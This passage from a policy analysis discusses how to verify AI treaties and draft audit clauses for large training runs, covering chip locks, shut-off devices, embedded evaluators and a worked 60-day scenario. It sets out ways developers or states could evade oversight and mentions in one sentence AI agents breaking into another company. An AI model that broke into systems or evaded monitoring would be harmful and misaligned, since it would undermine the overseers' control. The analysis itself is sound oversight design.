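Spies could also exploit a lock, so a government would have to trust that the lock did not leak data and that nobody had stolen the signing keys. Hidden antennas in UNSCOM's equipment gave Iraq a lasting argument against inspectors, and a hidden function in a chip would be harder to find. Publishing the design and letting each side test randomly chosen chips would reduce this risk, although a test might miss a change made in the factory.

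### Mutual shut-off devices

American and Chinese officials could install devices in each other's clusters that would let either side permanently disable the other's chips. A country planning to expel inspectors would know it could lose its clusters within minutes.

A shut-off device must receive a command to work, so the host could defeat it by cutting the cable, jamming the signal or removing the device before announcing the expulsion. A licensed chip avoids this weakness because it stops when it receives no signal. Designers could make the shut-off device act when it lost contact too, but then an ordinary network failure could destroy a cluster of, say, 100,000 chips, which cost about $3 billion at $30,000 each.

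Permanent damage also makes the device hard to use for small offences. A government might hesitate to destroy billions of dollars of equipment over a two-day delay in admitting inspectors. And in a crisis each side would have a reason to strike first, because disabling the other's clusters while blocking the command to its own would give it a lead that might last for years. Reversible shut-offs would lessen both problems, but would give the host time to repair or bypass the device.

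A shutdown can affect far more people than intended. In June 2026, the U.S. government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone for 18 days, according to Biometric Update. A wider, national shut-off could stop medical, financial and emergency services that had come to depend on AI, unless the agreement kept the chips those services used in separate clusters that could not train large models.

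### Data centres in third countries

The parties could also move their most important clusters to other countries. The inspected state would no longer control access to the site, so it could not expel the inspectors. If it left the agreement, the host country could cut its connection to the chips, confiscate them or destroy them. Iran similarly shipped most of its low-enriched uranium to Russia under the 2015 nuclear deal.

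Moving a country's main clusters abroad would require buildings and electricity but no new technology, since companies already run data centres in other countries. Each large site takes four to 12 months to build, so the whole move would probably take years.

The third country hosting the clusters would gain the inspected state's former power to turn inspectors away. It could also copy valuable models or demand payment, and either great power could threaten it. Splitting the clusters among several countries would limit the damage any one of them could do, but inspectors would have to deal with more governments. Users in the inspected state would lose service if a cable broke or the host confiscated the chips. Governments are unlikely to send their military computing abroad, so the method would mainly cover commercial training.

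Current policy is moving in the opposite direction. KJZZ reports that Trump said in November he would not allow American companies to build data centres outside the United States, and announced penalties for those that tried. French President Emmanuel Macron told the UN in September that every region should develop its own computing power.

### Would the leading states accept such terms?

Sceptics have strong evidence that states would not accept a shut-off device, which would let the country that is behind stop the one ahead. Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that the United States "totally rejects" any global scheme for controlling AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). Scher and colleagues themselves write that the political will for their proposed agreement does not exist and that the United States would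 lose its lead under it. Finke estimates that lead over China at about seven months.

The dispute over chip exports would complicate licensing. Trump wants to sell China only older chips and says he could accept selling none. He also pointed out that China makes its own. A lock in American-designed chips would not restrict Chinese-made chips unless Chinese factories installed it too, and American inspectors would need access to those factories to verify that they had.

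Governments have failed to agree on much less than the proposed AI treaties would require. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, writes that in early 1963 the gap between the American and Soviet positions on a complete ban on nuclear tests came down to the number of on-site inspections. The United States wanted seven a year and the Soviet Union offered three. They settled for a ban that left out underground tests and needed no inspectors. The MIRI draft would allow up to 20 challenge inspections a year in each country, in addition to the inspectors stationed at data centres. UN discussions of autonomous weapons began in 2013, and Goldberg's *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN* reports a recent setback in the effort to negotiate a binding treaty on them.

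Supporters reply that governments' views of the danger could change. Finke points out that states accepted unprecedented inspections under the NPT because they feared nuclear war, and assumes that any government ready to limit AI would be similarly afraid. Trump's position moved from rejecting global control in September to "joint guardrails" in November, although guardrails without inspectors would fit both positions.

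The NPT supports this reply only in part. The countries that accepted full inspections were those without nuclear weapons, while the five recognised nuclear powers chose which plants to open. An AI treaty would require the United States and China to accept the kind of inspections they have mostly asked of others. New START shows that great powers can admit each other's inspectors, but either side could leave on three months' notice and neither could disable the other's missiles. The United States and China might accept inspectors out of fear of AI well before they would accept a shut-off device.

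### Starting with smaller steps

Scher and colleagues also describe a gradual route. The United States and China would first issue a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals, banks or elections. They would begin tracking chips and funding research on verification. Later they would notify each other before large training runs and exchange confidential annual reports on their most consequential AI systems. These reports would include the location and capacity of their data centres but not the models themselves. The incident channel and the statement on military decisions fit the early part of this plan.

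Exchanges of notices and data centre lists involve no inspectors who could be expelled. A government can still stop sending notices at any time or lie in them. But it cannot take back a list of data centres it has already sent, and the other side can compare that list with satellite images and later use it as a first inventory. Exchanging the list early would be more valuable than another statement of principles.

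Each measure should have its own agreement. When Russia suspended New START, it promised to keep announcing missile launches because a separate agreement required it. Notices of training runs might likewise survive the collapse of a larger AI treaty if a separate agreement required them.

Countries without leading AI companies can also apply pressure by restricting access to their markets. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a proposal by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr that countries such as India, Japan and Brazil, together with EU members, should make access to their combined markets conditional on safety tests and independent audits. A company that shut out its auditors would lose customers without any decision by Washington or Beijing. This resembles the threat to remove Chinese companies from American stock exchanges and has a similar limit. It would not affect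 a government's secret cluster, which has no foreign customers.

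## How could audit rights for a training run be written?

An audit agreement should make training stop when the auditors lose access, so that a developer gains little by shutting them out. Of the arrangements that existed in late 2026, only the EU AI Act bars developers from refusing to let an outside body examine a model, and it may not apply while the model is still in training. The evaluators now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI are there under agreements that the companies could probably end.

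### Can developers end the access they give today?

Under Article 91 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can require the provider of a general-purpose AI model to hand over documents and information. If these are not enough to check compliance, or if the Commission is investigating a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access to the model through a software interface or other technical means, including source code. Under Article 101, a provider that refuses can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has had these powers since August 2026.

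A developer cannot lawfully end this access while it sells the model in Europe. But the act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, so it is uncertain whether the Commission could demand access during a run. The Commission also has to request access each time, and the articles do not provide for stationing anyone at a data centre.

Illinois is the first American state to require independent audits of AI developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The requirement begins in January 2028 and applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations. Under the engrossed bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the developer must hire and pay an auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may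 not depend on the audit's result. The auditor must receive "all materials reasonably necessary", but the developer can forbid note-taking and copying and can require that all the materials be read on its premises.

The Illinois audit mainly checks whether a developer follows its own published safety framework. It takes place once a year and does not monitor training runs in progress. The audit provisions also do not stop a developer from dismissing an auditor and hiring another. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* puts the penalties at $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip per hour, the first penalty would equal the cost of training on 100,000 chips for five hours.

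The companies' own programmes began in September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. In October Anthropic provided laptops, office space and access to internal systems similar to that of its own risk teams to six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can question in public. METR cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture.

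OpenAI announced narrower pilots in November. The nonprofit lab Transluce, one of the evaluators, has six weeks of access, which it acknowledges in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves Transluce's staff, decides on any request for more access, and does not let it publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Six people from Apollo Research will stay for four months, according to the lab's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI can withhold information from them on technical, security or intellectual property grounds, but not merely because it is unfavourable.

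Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilots but argues that they do not meet Altman's promise of employee-level access. In response to similar criticism, OpenAI said that no standards for such evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators. Both companies' terms protect evaluators' freedom to publish more than their right to stay. If either company removed an evaluator, the evaluator could presumably tell the public, but neither company appears to have promised to keep evaluators it no longer wants.

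The White House accord of September 2026 does not fill this gap. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed it and agreed to independent evaluations, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. But this oversight is voluntary, and the companies still have considerable control over what outsiders see, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out.

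| Arrangement | Who chooses the evaluator | Can the developer end access alone? | What it would risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The Commission | Not lawfully, once the model is on the European market | Up to 3 percent of turnover |
| Illinois law, from 2028 | The developer | It can change auditors but must hire one each year | $1 million for a first violation |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | Apparently yes | Public criticism |
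| OpenAI's pilots | OpenAI | Apparently yes | Public criticism |
| White House accord | The companies | Yes | Public and political criticism |

### Notice and appointment

The draft clauses below are for a single large run. Their time limits suit a cluster of 100,000 chips, which can perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about seven hours. An "appointing body" outside the developer's control chooses the auditors, and a "depositary" stores the evidence.

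> *Notice.* At least 30 days before starting a run that it expects to exceed 10²⁵ FLOP, the developer shall tell the appointing body the run's size, method, location, chips and end date. Further training of an existing model counts toward that model's total. If an unannounced run reaches that threshold, the developer shall pause it until auditors arrive.

Without notice, auditors might learn of a run only after it had finished. Thirty days' notice allows time to choose a team and record the state of the cluster before training begins. The rule on further training prevents a developer from splitting one large run into several small ones. Illinois counts computation in the same way.

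Developers may worry that a notice would reveal their plans to competitors. Anthropic (2023), itself a developer, proposed a confidential registry in a comment to the U.S. government. Developers would record a model's specifications, computing infrastructure, completion date and safety plans before training started. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, suggests confidential inventories of data-centre hardware, similar to the declarations states make to the IAEA. She thinks this is hardly feasible at present because no central authority can demand the inventories. A contract could avoid this problem by naming a private body to receive them.

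> *Appointment.* The appointing body shall choose the auditors and pay them from fees based on the size of each run. The developer may object to an auditor within five days because of a security risk or a conflict of interest. The appointing body shall decide any objection before the run begins.

This clause is meant to prevent capture. Illinois bans payment that depends on the audit's result, but auditors there will still know that the developer decides whom to hire next year. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and the two companies already had a joint business group. According to Tom's Guide, a group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. A draft federal bill, the "Great American AI Act", would have the government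 license auditors but let developers hire them, according to DLA Piper (2026). Licensing would exclude incompetent auditors, but the remaining auditors would still have an incentive to please the developers who hire them.

The appointing body could itself become too close to the industry or to a government. Fixed terms for its members and a second team that repeated a random part of each audit would help. A shortage of auditors may be harder to solve. METR is working with both Anthropic and OpenAI, which suggests few organisations have the necessary skills.

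The fees would be small compared with the cost of a large run. At $2 per chip-hour, renting 100,000 chips for 60 days costs $288 million. Repeating 3 percent of the training would cost about $8.6 million, and eight auditors at an assumed $40,000 a month each would cost $1.6 million over five months. The total is about 3.5 percent of the rental cost. Smaller developers would pay proportionally more for staff, which is a reason to exempt runs below the limit.

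### Access without letting the weights out

> *Access.* Auditors may enter the site at any hour, from seven days before the run until they complete a final inventory. They may read code, settings, data records, logs and internal messages about the run, test any checkpoint, and interview any employee in private. The developer may require them to work on its premises and use its equipment, but may not restrict what they examine.

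The clause gives auditors a standing right of access, so they don't need permission for each request. Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* reports that under OpenAI's pilot, Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation with an employee the company has not approved, and no evaluator can read the internal messaging system. Mowshowitz reports that Apollo also cannot publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. That rule would make it hard to cite an employee who contradicted the company's account. Auditors should at least be able to report such statements confidentially to the appointing body.

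Auditors also need enough time. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, three outside researchers got two days at OpenAI's offices, and later visits brought the total to six days. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the researchers had so much material to review that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than their own.

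American nuclear regulations give government inspectors access of this kind. Power plant operators must give resident inspectors an office and let them move around the plant as freely as regular employees, subject to the same security and safety checks. Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to regulators' practice of placing permanent inspectors in large banks.

The most serious objection is that an auditor could steal the weights, for profit or for a foreign intelligence service. Auditors can work without a copy of the weights by sending questions to a checkpoint on the developer's hardware, from a room where they may not bring their own devices. If the room's outgoing connection carried at most one megabit per second, a thief would need about six months to send out a trillion-weight model, which takes up two terabytes. Scher and Thiergart describe sealed areas inside a chip, called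 trusted execution environments, that could run only code both sides had approved and keep each side's secrets from the other. They warn that existing chips may not be secure enough against a well-resourced state.

Trade secrets need different protection. Anthropic can keep its model architecture from METR because METR is assessing risks and safety practices. Auditors of a training run need the architecture and the code to calculate how much computation the run should take and to repeat part of it. The developer could let them read this material in the secure room and take out only their conclusions. The appointing body would get the complete report, and the public would get a redacted version. At OpenAI, Transluce's complete findings go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which is a weaker safeguard because the committee is part of OpenAI's own structure.

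Restrictions on copying could leave expelled auditors without their evidence. Illinois, for example, would let a developer require auditors to leave all their notes on the premises. Auditors should be able to send encrypted notes to the depositary each day.

> *Deposits.* The developer shall send the depositary a fingerprint of every checkpoint within an hour of saving it, and hourly records of chip use, power and network traffic. Once a day it shall deposit a complete encrypted checkpoint and the auditors' encrypted notes.

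The daily checkpoint is necessary because fingerprints (hashes) are of little use if the developer refuses to hand over the files. To restart training exactly, auditors need the weights and some working data, which together can total about 14 terabytes for a trillion-weight model. A 10-gigabit-per-second connection would carry that in a little over three hours. This connection should be separate from the auditors' own and carry only encrypted files.

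The depositary would store the files without being able to read them. The parties could split the decryption key among the developer, the appointing body and an arbitrator, so that any two of them could open a file together. A thief would then need two parts of the key, and the developer could not stop the other two from opening a file. Each week the auditors would choose one file at random and open it with the developer at the site, to check that the developer was not depositing meaningless data.

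### Disputes, emergencies and misconduct

> *Replacement.* The developer may immediately bar one auditor whom it reasonably suspects of theft, disclosure of secrets or a serious safety breach. The other auditors shall stay, and the appointing body shall send a replacement within 48 hours. The developer needs the arbitrator's approval to bar a second auditor within 30 days.

This clause lets a developer act at once against a team member it suspects of theft, but prevents it from shrinking the team through repeated objections, as Iran did with the IAEA's team. The appointing body should vet two reserves before the run so that replacements do not have to wait for security checks.

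> *No suspension.* No dispute, unpaid fee, alleged breach or notice of termination suspends the audit. If auditors lose access to the site or the live records for six hours, for any reason, the developer shall pause the run until the auditors regain access.

The six-hour limit ensures that auditors miss less than 10²⁴ FLOP of computation. A smaller cluster could safely have a longer limit. The pause applies no matter who is at fault, so nobody has to prove bad faith before training stops.

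If a fire or cyberattack makes it necessary to clear the building, the developer may keep auditors out while the danger lasts, but it may not train during that time. In a real fire it would probably have to stop anyway. If a storm only cut the auditors' connection, they could restore access by going to the site. When the auditors' own mistake causes a pause, the appointing body's insurance should pay for the idle chips, at $4.8 million a day in this example, so that the developer is compensated without gaining the power to end the audit.

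> *Arbitration.* An arbitrator whom the parties chose before the run shall rule on any dispute within 72 hours. The arbitrator may replace auditors, restrict copying or order redactions, but may not end the audit while the run continues.

Transluce can take a disagreement to OpenAI's executives and then to the board committee, but not to anyone outside OpenAI's structure. Commercial arbitration can be fast. The Stockholm Chamber of Commerce gives an emergency arbitrator five days to decide, and the International Chamber of Commerce gives 15. If training continued, 100,000 chips could perform 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 15 days, so the automatic pause is necessary even if the arbitrator rules quickly. The arbitrator should also have an expert in AI training on call, since a lawyer could not judge within three days whether a technical excuse was true.

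### After termination, and if access stops

> *Survival.* Ending this agreement during a run does not end the audit. The duties to preserve evidence, admit auditors for a final inventory and accept arbitration continue until two years after the auditors complete that inventory.

The agreement could bar the developer from revoking the auditors' access during the training run. Otherwise, the developer could cancel the agreement and expel the auditors the same day. The audit should last until the run ends rather than until a fixed date, because the run may take longer than planned. Auditors should also keep access to the evidence for two years afterward, so they can re-examine it if the model later behaves in a way its developer did not report.

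> *Consequences.* When auditors certify that they have had no access for 24 hours, the appointing body shall publish that fact, the data-centre owner shall disconnect the chips, and the developer shall forfeit $20 million a day from a bank guarantee. The developer may not release or sell the model, or any model derived from it, until auditors complete the audit.

The certificate would record only the time the auditors asked to enter and the time the live records stopped. The depositary can independently confirm when the records stopped, which makes it difficult to issue a false certificate. The arbitrator could cancel a false one and order compensation.

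Auditors' loss of access should be made public immediately, because it reveals no technical secret. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. That delay is reasonable for detailed findings about a security flaw that others could exploit, but the agreement should set a limit, such as 30 days, so that an unfinished repair cannot delay a report indefinitely.

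### Contract, statute or treaty

| | Contract | Statute | Treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it binds | Those who sign | Every covered developer in the jurisdiction | Governments that join |
| Who can end it early | All the signatories together | The legislature or a court | All the parties together, if the text bars unilateral exit |
| Strongest consequence | Loss of rented chips and money | Loss of permission to train or sell | Sanctions, or loss of chips that need foreign licences |
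| Main gap | Developers that refuse to sign | The government's own projects, and developers abroad | A government can physically keep inspectors out |

A contract would be the quickest to adopt. The appointing body and the data-centre owner should also sign it, because otherwise the developer and the auditors could agree between themselves to cancel the audit. Investors, insurers or large customers could refuse to deal with a developer that did not sign. However, courts often award money instead of ordering a party to perform, and English and American courts can refuse to enforce a penalty that is out of proportion to the interest it protects. The parties would therefore have to explain in the contract why losing a day of access was worth $20 million. The contract would also be weak if the developer owned its data centre, because it would have to disconnect itself.

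A statute can bind developers that would never agree to audits voluntarily. It could make continuous audit access a condition of permission to train. Illinois will impose a similar kind of condition from January 2027, when large developers will be barred from developing frontier models in the state unless they have filed a current disclosure statement. However, American law limits surprise entry. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held that workplace safety inspectors generally need a warrant if the owner turns them away. A permit that required developers to consent to auditors' entry might reduce this problem, and a judge could issue a warrant within hours if the statute set out clear grounds.

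The legislature could still repeal the law, and a developer could move its run abroad. A government would probably want to exempt military or intelligence projects, and that exemption would leave out some of the runs that most worry other countries.

A treaty could include those projects. The government would take on the developer's duties, pass laws to bind its companies, and accept an international body's choice of inspectors. The survival clause would matter most here because a departing state would otherwise owe nothing further. A 72-hour ruling would not be unusually fast for a treaty, since the Chemical Weapons Convention's council has only 12 hours to stop a challenge inspection.

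### An illustrative 60-day run

Suppose a statute contains all these clauses, and a developer rents 100,000 chips for a 60-day run. At the training speed calculated earlier, the run will use about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The developer saves a checkpoint every six hours. On day 25 of training, it accuses one auditor of copying weights and shuts out the whole audit team. All names, prices and events are invented.

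| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| −30 | The developer gives notice. The appointing body names six auditors and two reserves. |
| −25 | The developer objects to an auditor who owns shares in a competitor. The appointing body replaces her five days later. |
| −7 | The auditors count the chips, install sensors and take a fingerprint of the starting weights. |
| 0 | Training and daily deposits begin. |
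| 25, 09:00 | The developer cancels all six auditors' passes, although it may bar only the one it suspects. The depositary holds 100 fingerprints and 25 complete checkpoints. |
| 25, 15:00 | The six-hour limit passes and the developer must pause. It has done at most 9 × 10²³ FLOP unseen. |
| 26, 09:00 | The auditors certify the loss of access. The appointing body publishes the fact, the data-centre owner disconnects the chips, and the daily penalty begins. |
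| 27, 09:00 | A reserve is ready to replace the suspected auditor. |
| 28, 09:00 | The arbitrator orders the developer to admit the other five auditors and the reserve. The suspected auditor stays out while an investigator examines the evidence. |

If the developer obeys on day 28, the auditors spend two days comparing the power records with the deposits and repeating the last stretch of training. The run resumes on day 30 and ends on about day 65. The developer has lost $40 million in penalties and about $23 million in rent for idle chips. The developer owes the penalties even if the theft was real, because it had no reason to exclude the other five auditors. It could claim compensation for the theft from the employer of the auditor responsible.

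The developer might also ignore the order to pause on the first afternoon. It could then train unseen for 24 hours, performing about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP before the data-centre owner disconnected the chips. That is less than 2 percent of the planned run, but more than three times the amount the six-hour limit was meant to allow. A stricter agreement could have the owner disconnect the chips after six hours, but broken cables might then cause more shutdowns.

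If the developer owned the data centre and defied every order, it could finish training on day 60 after another 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. It would owe $680 million in penalties and could not lawfully sell the model, though it could still use it in secret. The appointing body and the arbitrator could open the checkpoint from day 25 and test the model as it was after 42 percent of its planned training. The tests might reveal some dangerous abilities but miss any that appeared later. A court could also order the electricity company to cut the site's power, or send police to let the auditors in. If the developer were a government bound by a treaty, the other parties would have the same deposits and proof of a breach, but nobody could force the government to let the auditors in.
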